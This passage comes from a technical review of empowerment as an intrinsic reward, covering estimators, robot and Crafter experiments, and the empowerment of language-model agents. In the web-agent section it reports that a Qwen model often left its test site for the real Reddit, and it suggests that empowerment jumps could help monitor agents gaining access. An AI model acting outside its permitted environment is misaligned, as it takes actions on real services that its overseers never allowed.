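$$\hat I=H(Z\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(Z\mid S_+,s)\big].$$

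Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, write out the error for the version with actions in place of skills. For skills it is

$$I-\hat I=\mathbb{E}_{S_+}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid S_+,s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid S_+,s)\big)\Big].$$

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so $\hat I$ is a lower bound on $I$, known as the variational lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced in 2003. The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones. Training the decoder requires only samples. The agent picks a skill, carries it out, and adjusts the decoder to assign that skill a higher probability given the outcome.

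Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, so that $H(Z\mid s)=2$ bits. The estimate depends on how well the decoder does:

| Decoder's guess | Average of $\log_2 q$ | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, and always right | 0 | 2 |
| Always 70% on the right skill | −0.51 | 1.49 |
| Always 25% on each skill | −2 | 0 |
| 97% on one skill, 1% on each of the others, right half the time | −3.34 | −1.34 |

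The last row shows that an overconfident decoder can push the estimate below zero, although mutual information itself can't be negative.

Even the best decoder sometimes has to guess. In the hall with four doors, where two of the four skills lead to the same room, it assigns each of those two a probability of one half when the agent ends up in that room, and it identifies the other two skills with certainty. The average of $\log_2 q$ is then −0.5, and the estimate is 1.5 bits, which is the effective empowerment of the four skills.

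The agent also has to improve the skills. With $N$ equally likely skills, it can treat

$$r=\log_2 N+\log_2 q(z\mid s_+,s)$$

as a reward for the skill it has just carried out, and use ordinary reinforcement learning. A skill earns a high reward by ending somewhere that gives it away. If the two skills that share a room drift apart, the decoder can tell them apart more often and both earn more.

The estimate is at most the effective empowerment of the current skills, which is at most potential empowerment. A low estimate could therefore mean that the agent has little control, that it hasn't yet learned good skills, or that its decoder is bad, and you can't tell which from the estimate alone.

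### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to estimate empowerment this way with deep networks and camera-like images. Their decoder predicted the sequence of actions, one at a time, from the images before and after it. They trained another network to output the empowerment of any state directly. They also had to limit the entropy of the action distribution, because the maximised quantity could otherwise grow without limit.

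They checked the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could still compute exact empowerment with Blahut-Arimoto. With a horizon of five steps, the estimated and exact maps of empowerment peaked in the same places. In the two-room layout, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an $R^2$ of 0.90. This is one of the few direct checks of a learned estimator against exact values, but it covers only worlds small enough that the estimator isn't needed.

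The method uses open-loop action sequences, so it underestimates control in random environments. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced the sequences with closed-loop skills and measured the difference in grids where the world pushed the agent in a random direction after every step. On a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, an agent following 25-step open-loop plans could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 states (2.2 bits), while the closed-loop agent could reach the equivalent of 45.9 (5.5 bits).

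In another test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, but the handwriting was random each time. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 possible pairs of digits. The empowerment estimate corresponded to 99.5 states, because the handwriting didn't depend on the agent's choices and so added nothing to the estimate.

Gregor and colleagues reported that their first algorithm, which used labelled skills, worked with linear functions and a few skills but failed when they used neural networks instead. They got it to work by alternately training the policy with the reward frozen and the reward with the policy frozen. With a continuous range of skills, only some runs succeeded.

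The method can also discourage exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the decoder has never seen that state and probably predicts the wrong skill, so the agent gets a low reward. The agent therefore tends to refine its control over familiar places instead of extending it to new ones.

Later work eased the first problem. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) reports that a 2018 method achieved stable training on continuous control tasks by fixing the skills' probabilities in advance and favouring policies with high entropy.

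Gregor and colleagues' own remedy was a second algorithm with no skill labels. It trains the decoder to infer each action from the final observation, which gives the decoder a fixed target. This version scaled better, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that its reward is biased when the world is random, so it can settle on behaviour that falls short of maximal empowerment.

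Karl and colleagues instead gave the agent a model of the world. If the model is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome, and therefore the decoder's prediction. It can then improve the action distribution and the decoder together, without the separate limit on entropy. If the equations of motion are unknown, the agent first learns a model from its raw sensor readings. This method is fast enough for real-time control, but it measures the agent's control over the model, so the estimate misses anything the model leaves out, such as a door.

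A final approach does not use a decoder. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) estimates empowerment from images by learning an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents each image. The method uses a latent Gaussian channel, choosing the embedding so that the outcome is roughly a matrix times the actions, plus Gaussian noise. Water-filling then gives the capacity without an inner search. The method shares the limits of other linear approximations, and it is still open-loop because the actions are fixed in advance.

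### Recognising the outcome among others

Decoding gets harder as the thing to decode gets bigger. If an action is a paragraph of text, the decoder would have to assign a probability to every paragraph the agent might have written. Contrastive methods replace this with a multiple-choice question. A network receives a state, an action and $K$ possible outcomes, of which one really followed and the others come from elsewhere in the data. It gives each outcome a score $f$, and training raises the score of the real one relative to the rest. The resulting bound, known as InfoNCE, is

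$$I\ \ge\ \log_2 K+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{e^{f(\text{real})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(j)}}\right].$$

With eight candidates, a network that always picks the right one gives an estimate of 3 bits, and one that scores them all equally gives 0. The estimate can't exceed 3 bits, even if the true value is 6, because picking one out of eight never requires more than 3 bits of information.

### Learning from recordings

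All these methods need an agent that can act, because a skill has to be run before the decoder can compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. Robotics laboratories often have large stores of recorded behaviour instead, without labels for what anyone was trying to do. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate potential empowerment from such recordings alone.

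They begin by noting that the effective empowerment of a set of skills depends only on where each skill leads. If $p^z(s_+\mid s)$ is the distribution of states in which skill $z$ might be when a random clock stops, then with $K$ equally likely skills

$$E_{\text{eff}}(s)=\frac1K\sum_{z}\mathbb{E}_{s_+\sim p^z}\left[\log_2\frac{p^z(s_+\mid s)}{\frac1K\sum_{z'}p^{z'}(s_+\mid s)}\right].$$

If four skills lead to four separate regions, each skill's probability in its own region is four times the average across skills, and the result is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same region, the ratio to the average is 1 and the result is 0 bits. Bayes' rule gives the ideal decoder from the same distributions, so there is no need to train one.

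The first step is to learn these distributions from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. They satisfy a recursion:

$$p^z(s_+\mid s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,p^z(s_+\mid s')+\begin{cases}1-\gamma & \text{if } s_+ \text{ is } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At each step, the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$; otherwise the agent moves to $s'$ and continues as skill $z$ would. For example, suppose a corridor has cells 1, 2 and 3, the skill always goes right and stays at the end, and $\gamma=0.5$. One recording shows a move from 1 to 2, another shows a move from 2 to 3, and a third shows an agent waiting in 3. The probability that the skill ends in cell 3 is 1 from cell 3, 0.5 from cell 2 and 0.25 from cell 1, because each extra move multiplies it by $\gamma$. The recursion finds the value for cell 1 by combining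 the recordings, even though none of them goes from 1 to 3.

In practice, a network maps states, actions and skills into a 256-dimensional space, where each skill's future is modeled as a Gaussian distribution around a point. This makes sampling easy but forces every future into the same shape. The experiments used 50 skills, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the sampled future state is about 99 steps ahead on average.

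The second step improves the skills. For each skill, the program estimates how a different action now would change $E_{\text{eff}}$ if everything afterwards stayed the same, and shifts the skill towards actions that make its future easier to distinguish from those of the other skills. A penalty keeps the skills near the recorded actions, because the learned distributions are unreliable for actions that nobody tried. Garg and colleagues also add a little noise to every action. Without this noise, skills in a deterministic continuous world would count as perfectly distinct whenever their paths never shared a state after the start, even if the paths were very close together. This is a version of the problem of infinite empowerment without noise.

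Both steps run together for a million updates. The last step draws samples from the clouds and puts them into the formula for $E_{\text{eff}}$. Because the distributions are learned, the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound and can be too high or too low.

### Maps that look right

The tests used OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the estimate peaked at the two junctions and fell in corners and dead ends. In an arena with a ball, the estimate peaked around the ball, where the robot can dribble it, kick it or walk away. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, the estimate dropped sharply at every teleporter entrance.

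Garg and colleagues also tracked the estimate over time. It rose as the robot walked up to the ball, dropped when the robot kicked the ball out of reach, and rose again as the robot caught up. For a robot arm, it rose while the gripper approached and grasped a block, fell while the arm carried the block through the air, and rose when the arm put it down. They attribute the fall to the gripper having to stay closed, which leaves the arm with fewer options. That explanation makes sense, but a rise would also make sense, because an arm holding a block can put it anywhere.

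These maps could not be checked against exact values of potential empowerment, because computing those would mean searching over all policies in a continuous world. Garg and colleagues instead judged the maps by eye, in places where the layout suggests where the peaks should be. The collapse at the teleporters is the most convincing of these checks, because an estimator that merely rewarded variety would have produced a peak there.

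When the recordings near the ball consisted mostly of dribbling, and the penalty for departing from recorded actions was ten times the standard value, the map showed a dip at the ball instead of a peak, because all the skills had become dribbling and were indistinguishable. The map looks right only if the penalty lies within a range of about a factor of ten, and that range would be hard to find without already knowing what the map should look like. The amount of action noise mattered much less.

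The four comparison methods did worse, although Garg and colleagues had to adapt them from methods meant for agents that can act:

- A contrastive estimator found the broad pattern, but with a lot of noise.
- A second contrastive estimator, which drew its alternative actions from a learned imitation of the recorded behaviour, failed to produce a useful map.
- An estimator based on the Donsker-Varadhan bound, another lower bound on mutual information, gave values with practically no limit.
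- A method that labels recorded behaviour with skills sat at its ceiling almost everywhere.

Only the last of these measures the same quantity as the new method. The other three measure how much a single recorded action reveals about the future, so their maps would differ from the new method's even if they worked perfectly.

Garg and colleagues then froze the estimator and used it to guide a new agent that had to reach distant goals with no reward on the way. Paying the agent for every moment of high empowerment would encourage it to stay put. Instead, its bonus depends on the highest empowerment anywhere along its path, so it loses nothing by moving on. They tried nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five runs each:

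| Task | Recordings with which the bonus helped | Recordings with which it made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | ordinary play; noisy actions | none |
| Walking a maze | long routes; short fragments | near-random wandering |
| Maze with teleporters | short fragments | long routes |
| Pushing a ball | none | long routes; short fragments |

The bonus did not improve results on the ball task, which had one of the clearest maps, so a plausible map does not guarantee a useful bonus. In the first three tasks, the bonus did improve another exploration method, which rewards novelty. Garg and colleagues tried three bonus sizes for each combination and reported the best. The plain agent had no such setting to tune, so small gains are hard to interpret.

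### Agents that read and write

In a language-model agent, a language model reads text, such as the contents of a web page, and replies with an action, such as a click. Different texts can describe the same situation. An estimator that compares only the wording will count "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built an estimator called EELMA for this case. It turns every observation and action into 32 numbers, with the help of a language model that places similar texts near each other. Two contrastive scorers then learn to recognise the real future observation $o_*$. One sees the current observation $o$, and the other also sees the action $a$. After training, their scores are approximately

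$$f(o,a,o_*)\approx\log\frac{p(o_*\mid o,a)}{p(o_*)},\qquad g(o,o_*)\approx\log\frac{p(o_*\mid o)}{p(o_*)}.$$

Subtracting $g$ from $f$ cancels $p(o_*)$, and the average of $f-g$ is how much the action reveals about the future beyond what the current page reveals. Each scorer maximises a lower bound, but their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

This is effective empowerment, because it does not maximise over behaviour. It is a narrow form that measures only the information in a single action, using the agent's own action probabilities. An agent that always took the same action in the same situation would score zero, however well it performed. The agents in the experiments do vary their actions, partly because their prompts give them many different goals.

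Song and colleagues checked EELMA against values computed by direct counting in a text version of a grid with movable boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they paraphrased the observations, the typical error in the grid was 0.30 bits for direct counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA. Agents told to reason step by step before acting had 0.19 bits of empowerment in the grid, compared with 0.01 without that instruction, and they also earned more reward.

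Song and colleagues ran a harder test on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on four sites. On three of the sites, the correlation between empowerment and performance was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks were difficult for their reasoning about prices rather than their navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, below the roughly 0.50 that a rank correlation needs to be significant at the 5 per cent level with 16 independent points. Simpler measures did worse. The entropy of the pages an agent visited, for example, had a correlation of only 0.16 with performance.

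"Performance" here means discounted reward, which favours agents that finish quickly. The relationship with empowerment looks different if success rate is the measure instead. On the imitation of Reddit, o3 had the highest success rate but the lowest empowerment. It completed 17 per cent of its tasks with 0.39 bits of empowerment, while GPT-4o completed 14 per cent with 0.71 bits and GPT-4o-mini completed 5 per cent with 0.42 bits.

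Two cases show that estimated empowerment can rise for reasons other than skill at the task. Qwen had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks but performed badly. In 41 per cent of its runs it had left the test site, often for the real Reddit, where its actions had many effects that didn't help with the task. The second case is τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customer requests by calling software tools. Among three sizes of Qwen model, empowerment rose with performance on airline requests, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. On retail requests, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models made many kinds of invalid tool call and got back many kinds of error message, so their actions predicted what they would see next.

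A correlation between empowerment and success can therefore show that the estimate is a usable stand-in for ability among particular agents on particular tasks, but not that control makes them succeed. A better model may both vary its actions more sensibly and solve more tasks for some third reason. Song and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the link, but it assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, which is not at all true of the goals people give web agents.

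The estimate may be more useful for picking out moments within a run. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shopping site's administration page, so that an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average and typing an invalid one −0.11, although the estimator had no information that logging in mattered. The difference between valid and invalid usernames could easily have been chance, as only 22 were invalid. Someone monitoring an agent could use a jump in the estimate as a sign that the agent had just gained access to something. But the comparison covered only typed credentials, so it is unclear how many harmless clicks would produce a similar jump.

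## What does an agent do when empowerment is its reward?

When they maximise empowerment, a pendulum balances upright and a robot in a maze heads for a well-connected cell. Both gain empowerment by changing their own position in a world that otherwise stays the same. An agent that can move parts of the world can also gain empowerment by rebuilding its surroundings.

### Building with blocks

Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* tests this in a simulated world of cubes inspired by Minecraft. Each location contains air, a block of earth or the agent. On each turn the agent chooses one of twelve actions. It can step in any of four directions, reach into any of the six neighbouring locations, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. Reaching picks up a block if the agent isn't carrying one, and puts the block down if it is.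 Blocks stay where the agent puts them, even in mid-air, but the agent falls if there is nothing beneath it.

The agent follows the next-state rule and has an exact model of its world. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, so for each possible next state the agent tries 1,000 of them at random and counts the different positions they lead to. If one sequence in 1,000 leads to a certain position, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of finding that position. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance drops to 10 per cent. The agent therefore favours positions that it can reach by many routes, and it doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation.

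Three agents started in identical worlds, three blocks wide, three blocks deep and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. They differed only in how they could move. These are typical results after 1,000 turns:

- The climbing agent, which can step up one block at a time, dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
- The walking agent, which can't step up, left the ground almost untouched. It could never have climbed out of a hole.
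- The flying agent dug a shaft down the middle and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. It often left the corners standing.

Salge, Glackin and Polani also calculated how much empowerment each agent would have had in the others' worlds. The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment than the other in the world it had built itself. The walker had less than either of them, even in the world it had kept flat for itself. So the agents had adapted their worlds to their own bodies. A staircase gives more empowerment to any later agent that can climb, whereas an agent that walks to a good spot in a maze doesn't change the maze for later agents.

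Oddly, the walker's count of reachable positions includes those it could reach by digging, but it keeps those options only by never digging. A variant called "sustainable empowerment" counts only the states from which the agent could return, so positions at the bottom of a hole would add nothing.

In another test, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from the larger part of its world. An agent next to lava dies, which leaves it with 0 bits of empowerment. Within 50 turns, the agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and walked across. It compared only the states one step ahead, so it did not plan the bridge. Picking up a block raised its estimated empowerment a little, and placing the block raised it again. The random sampling probably helped, because the sampled count keeps rising as more 15-step sequences get across, whereas an exact count would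 include the far side as soon as one sequence reached it.

In the last test, lava spread from the opposite corner every five turns. None of the agents died in about 50 runs. They all started from the same position but found different ways to survive. Most put down a block and stood on it. Others dug a cave, closed the roof and went on tunnelling, and some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. In the paper's plotted examples, the agent in the cave ended up with more empowerment than the one on the block. But a greedy agent can't choose between such outcomes in advance, and its outcome depended on what it happened to have built before the lava arrived.

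This is good evidence that one measure can produce building, bridging and self-preservation without a separate reward for each. But the worlds were tiny and fully predictable, and only the agent's position counted as an outcome, so everything it built helped it move around. Salge, Glackin and Polani suggest that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it might build other kinds of structure.

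### An agent that has to learn everything

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues gave the same motive to agents that start out with no model of their world. Their algorithm is called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains a skill policy, which probes a state by running skills from it, and a gathering policy, which moves to states where the probes score well. Each round of training goes like this:

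1. The gathering policy runs for 100 steps. The state it reaches becomes the start state $s_0$.
2. The agent picks a skill $z$ at random and follows it for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot tasks and 900 in the survival game Crafter.
3. A decoder learns to tell from the start state and a later state which skill the agent was following.
4. The skill policy earns a reward for reaching states that give its skill away.
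5. The program averages the expected skill reward over eight random skills. This average is the estimate of the state's empowerment, and the gathering policy receives it as a reward.

The estimate uses the variational lower bound. The order of the first two steps mattered. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, both from the usual starting point, the skills were still meaningful there. But the gathering policy no longer reached the middle of an open arena and didn't reliably reach a set of blocks. It needs estimates for the places it is moving towards, where the skill policy had not been trained.

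The decoder also has a deliberately restricted form. Each skill is a direction in a space that the program learns, and a network $\phi$ turns every state into a point in that space. The score for skill $z$ is

$$f(s_0,s_+,z)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,z\cdot\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. A skill scores highly when it takes the agent a long way in its own direction, which pushes the skills to spread out.

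### Three tasks for simulated robots

In the arena with the four-legged robot and the ball, Ji and colleagues first counted all 42 variables as outcomes. Under the gathering policy, the robot walked from a corner to the central area and stayed there. The skills then spread out across the floor, as the maze examples suggested they would.

When only the ball's position counted, the gathering policy walked the robot to the ball, and the skills kicked or dribbled it in different directions. The robot started most of the way to the ball in this version. In the task with three cubes, the gripper moved behind the cubes and waited there, and each skill then knocked them to a different place.

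Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods that estimate open-loop empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende's and one that uses a latent Gaussian channel. In the open arena, the robot barely moved under either method. Under the second, it sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where little can be done with it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because no complete code for either method was public, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, and in a preliminary check it failed to find the upright position of a pendulum. It is hard to know how much of its failure comes from the method and how much from the new implementation.

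### Tools and houses in Crafter

Crafter is a harder test because useful actions depend on earlier ones. A player needs wood to build a crafting table and the table to make tools, while zombies and skeletons attack. The game defines 22 achievements, such as collecting stone or defeating an enemy. Ji and colleagues used a fast reimplementation called Craftax-Classic and gave the agent no reward for any of the achievements.

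After a billion training steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier result cited for an agent driven only by intrinsic motivation is about 5.5 with the same amount of training. However, the billion steps don't include the additional 0.9 steps per counted step that SEE used to copy a state and try out fresh skills from it. This is possible in a simulator, but a physical robot can't return to an earlier state in the same way.

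In one episode, the gathering policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword. From that same point, different skills led the agent to sleep and wake up, make a pickaxe, plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy. The agent had become able to do more things before it did any of them, as an empowerment reward is meant to encourage.

The evidence is weakest for the most striking behaviours. The paper's examples of rapid tool-making, fighting off enemies and building a "house" from plants and crafting tables each come from a single seed, one of several training runs that differ only in their random numbers. For building, the paper also shows selected pictures of blocks placed in the other four runs, so the agents altered their surroundings in all five. But Ji and colleagues don't report how often an agent built a shelter or whether shelters helped it survive.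 Without those figures, it's hard to rule out chance, since an agent that places objects at random will sometimes end up behind a wall.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was 1 for every step it stayed alive. They say that this agent learned only to survive and never took up the more complex crafting, but they give no figures. If so, empowerment gives an agent a reason to do more once it can survive.

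The reward for a skill in SEE has a second part, which subtracts what other skills would have scored. The reward estimates empowerment only when this part is included, but the subtraction discourages exploration, so SEE leaves it out at first and phases it in between 30 and 80 per cent of the way through training. An agent that never included it reached the most achievements, more than nine, and one that included it from the beginning reached far fewer than the standard version. This suggests that some of the achievements are due to exploration, since the agent with the most wasn't maximising an estimate of empowerment.

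### High scores for tiny movements

An agent can also score well without doing anything that people would call control. Suppose a robot has 50 skills, and each one holds a knee joint at an angle one thousandth of a degree from the next. If the decoder receives the exact angle, it can always identify the skill, and the estimate is $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits. The robot would get the same score for learning to walk to 50 different places, which is much harder than learning to hold its knee at slightly different angles.

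Ji and colleagues used two defences against this. They added random noise to the states that the decoder sees during training, the usual remedy in continuous worlds, and they used the restricted decoder. When they replaced it with a more flexible one, the robot's skills barely moved the ball. Over the whole of training the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for standard SEE. In the task without the ball, the flexible decoder reported higher empowerment while the robot did worse on every measure of its movement. (Estimates from different decoders aren't strictly comparable, but they should at least not go up when behaviour gets worse.)

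Even with these defences, the strict definition failed in the open arena. Empowerment is the information between skill and outcome given the start state, and a decoder trained that way learned to pick up small disturbances around each particular start. The gathering policy then hardly moved. For the robot tasks, Ji and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, which estimates

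$$I(Z;S_0,S_+)=I(Z;S_0)+I(Z;S_+\mid S_0).$$

The last term is the effective empowerment of the skills. The term before it is zero if the agent picks the skill independently of $S_0$, but not halfway along a path, because a robot that is already near the east wall is probably following the skill that goes east. The decoder's score therefore partly reflects where the robot already is. In Crafter, the strict version worked better. The looser version's estimate collapsed, though its agent still unlocked many achievements.

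A rising estimate alone therefore does not show that an agent is gaining control. Ji and colleagues recognise this and judge their agents by separate measures, such as the distance to the ball. Such measures are available only when someone already knows what the agent should be doing.

### Getting stuck on a toy

Control can be real but pointless. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent obsessed with a switch that has many settings. If the agent could choose any of 64 settings in one step, the switch would offer 6 bits, while the maze robot has only 2.32 bits at a crossroads. An agent that accumulates one-step empowerment would stay at the switch forever. The article compares this to addiction to video games, which also respond immediately and predictably to whatever the player does. Curious agents, which seek prediction errors, have the opposite weakness and can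 get stuck watching random noise.

Anatoly Belikov, who wrote the article, doubts that a better reward formula can solve this and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would lose some of its actions or move less reliably. Its empowerment would fall, giving it a reason to recharge. He expects such an agent to alternate between foraging and play, as animals do. This is a proposal for an experiment, and it seems to solve only part of the problem. A limited battery makes the agent leave the switch from time to time, but the switch still offers 6 bits when the battery is full, so the agent will come back. Competition from other agents, which Belikov also suggests, could drive it away for longer, unless each agent ends up with its own switch.

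A related failure arises when an agent reacts to what it sees and is rewarded for any link between its actions and the final state. Belikov imagines a dealer who stacks red and black cards on a table while a robot waves left for red and right for black. After ten cards, someone who looks at the stack can work out all ten waves, so the waves and the stack share 10 bits of mutual information, although the robot has influenced nothing. Measuring each action's uncertainty given what the robot has just seen removes the reward for copying. But a robot with a notebook would then earn the most reward by filling it with random symbols.

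### How much the designer still decides

One way to keep an agent from pursuing control of a useless switch is to leave the switch out of the empowerment calculation. Ji and colleagues did something like this in Crafter by counting only the inventory. But many of Crafter's 22 achievements consist of collecting a material or making a tool, which also changes the inventory. The achievement count therefore partly tests whether the agent did what the choice of variables had steered it towards.

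In the robot arena, the robot went to the middle of the floor when empowerment was calculated from 42 variables, and to the ball when it was calculated from two. Both results are equally correct measurements of empowerment, so the designer can't use the measure to decide which variables to include.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv let the agent's sensors determine this choice, and for animals one could say that evolution has made it. The Crafter agent's sensors don't determine it. The agent can sense its health, its hunger and the landscape, and it uses all of them to decide what to do, but a person chose to leave them out of the score. In the robot tasks, the designer also chose the amount of noise, which sets the size of the smallest movement that counts.

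Empowerment therefore still required some choices by the designer in these experiments. But nobody told the agent what any of the twelve inventory entries was worth, or that it had to get wood before a table and a table before a sword. A designer who wanted the same behaviour from ordinary rewards would probably have had to assign a number to each of those steps. Empowerment was useful because it replaced many detailed choices with a few coarse ones, but it isn't a universal motive that works in any agent without adjustment.

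### Adding empowerment to a reward

Most people who build agents do have a task in mind, and for them the question is whether empowerment helps an agent learn it. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya investigated this in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*. They expected empowerment to be most useful early on, when an agent knows too little to find much reward. Their first method has the agent maximise

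$$\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log_2\frac{p(a_t\mid s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right),$$

where $R$ is the task's reward and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The fraction compares how easily one could guess the action after seeing its result with how easily one could have guessed it beforehand. If the agent picks evenly among four actions that lead to four different cells, the probability of a correct guess rises from 1/4 to 1, and the bonus is 2 bits.

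To earn this bonus, the agent has to keep varying its actions, which can get in the way when the task calls for one particular action. The second method avoids this by learning about empowerment separately and then adding a bonus that depends only on the state. This rewards the agent for having many options rather than for using them, so it can choose its actions purely for their consequences.

Both methods use one-step empowerment and account for the longer term by summing over time. In a grid world with a goal in the lower left corner, the values with $\beta$ alone were highest in the open area at the upper right and lowest in corners and dead ends. With $\alpha$ alone, they were highest near the goal, and intermediate weights gave a mixture. However, summing one-step empowerment can miss control that takes several actions. Belikov's example is a lamp that lights only if two successive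 button presses differ. If the agent can't see or remember its first press, neither press has any predictable effect by itself, so the one-step values add up to 0, although the pair of presses gives 1 bit.

Leibfried and colleagues then tested both methods on robots in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, with ten runs per experiment. The clearest benefit was faster early learning, which both methods showed on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the first method helped a four-legged robot, and the second helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the first method had beaten two of the three standard algorithms on every task except the hopper, but it wasn't consistently better than the third, soft actor-critic, which was the strongest at the time. Adding the second method's bonus to soft actor-critic helped on some tasks but not others.

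Leibfried and colleagues attribute the mixed results to conflicts between reward and empowerment. For example, suppose the exit of a maze lies in a dead end with 1 bit of empowerment, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. With $\alpha=1$ and a bonus of $\beta$ per bit, staying at the exit is worth $1+\beta$ per step, while staying at a crossroads with 2.32 bits is worth $2.32\beta$. If $\beta$ is more than about 0.76, the agent is better off at the crossroads and will never settle at the exit. A smaller $\beta$ avoids the conflict but gives the agent less guidance at the start. They suggest changing the balance during training, but left this for later work.

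### Empowerment first, reward later

The extreme version of such a schedule is to train an agent on empowerment alone before giving it a task. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, propose this as a counterpart to the pre-training of language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before being adapted to a particular use. They calculate the empowerment of every state, train a policy with those values as its reward, and then continue training the same policy on the new task, changing only the reward. Unlike the skill-learning methods, this produces a single policy with no skill labels.

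They first had to deal with the choice of horizon. On their grid, 32-step empowerment was almost the same everywhere, which is the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" again. Their solution is "discounted empowerment", which adds up the values for many horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

$$E_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k E_{k+1}(s).$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode and $\lambda$ is at most 1. If the long-horizon values are equal in all states, the short-horizon values determine which state is better. $E_\lambda$ sums over horizons from a single state, whereas the discounted sum of potential empowerment runs over the states an agent visits. An agent can combine the two by receiving $E_\lambda$ as its reward at each step.

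Schneider and colleagues tried the scheme with five kinds of learning agent, including two that saw the grid only as an image. The agents had to reach a goal cell in a deterministic world or one where they sometimes veered left or right. The researchers report that pre-training made later learning faster, and that policies trained on long-horizon empowerment needed little data to adapt.

A plausible reason is that a pre-trained agent already knows how to get out of corners and dead ends, which helps with most goals. Pre-training should help least when the goal lies in a dead end, because the agent then has to unlearn some of this. The grid also makes the method look easier to apply than it is. Calculating every state's empowerment requires knowing where each action leads, and a program that knows this could already work out the shortest path to any goal. Pre-training would be more valuable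 in a world where the agent has to estimate empowerment from its own experience, but Schneider and colleagues leave such complex settings to future research.

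## Does empowerment explain how people and other animals behave?

The Crafter agent gathered wood and made tools because its programmers had made empowerment its reward. Nobody did this for a crow or a toddler, but Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv conjectured in 2005 that evolution had given animals a similar drive. The conjecture could mean several things:

- **Computation:** an animal's brain works out something like empowerment and uses it to decide what to do.
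- **Behaviour:** the animal acts as if its brain did this, whatever actually happens inside.
- **Selection:** evolution favours bodies and senses that give animals more empowerment.

The claim that an animal behaves as if it were maximizing empowerment and the claim that it actually estimates empowerment need separate evidence. Someone running to catch a ball behaves as if she were solving equations of motion, but she may only be keeping the ball at a steady angle in her field of view. Similarly, a mouse that stays near the junctions of its burrow might be estimating how many places it can reach, or it might just dislike dead ends.

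### Evolving a sensor

In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues simulated selection for empowerment. Their agent moves on an endless grid with a signal, such as a smell, that spreads from a source and weakens with the square of the distance. At each of four steps, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Its sensor has up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body, none more than 10 cells away along either axis, and registers only which detector receives the strongest signal.

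The program started with random sensors, added and removed detectors at random, and kept the five best sensors in each generation. A sensor's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each detector.

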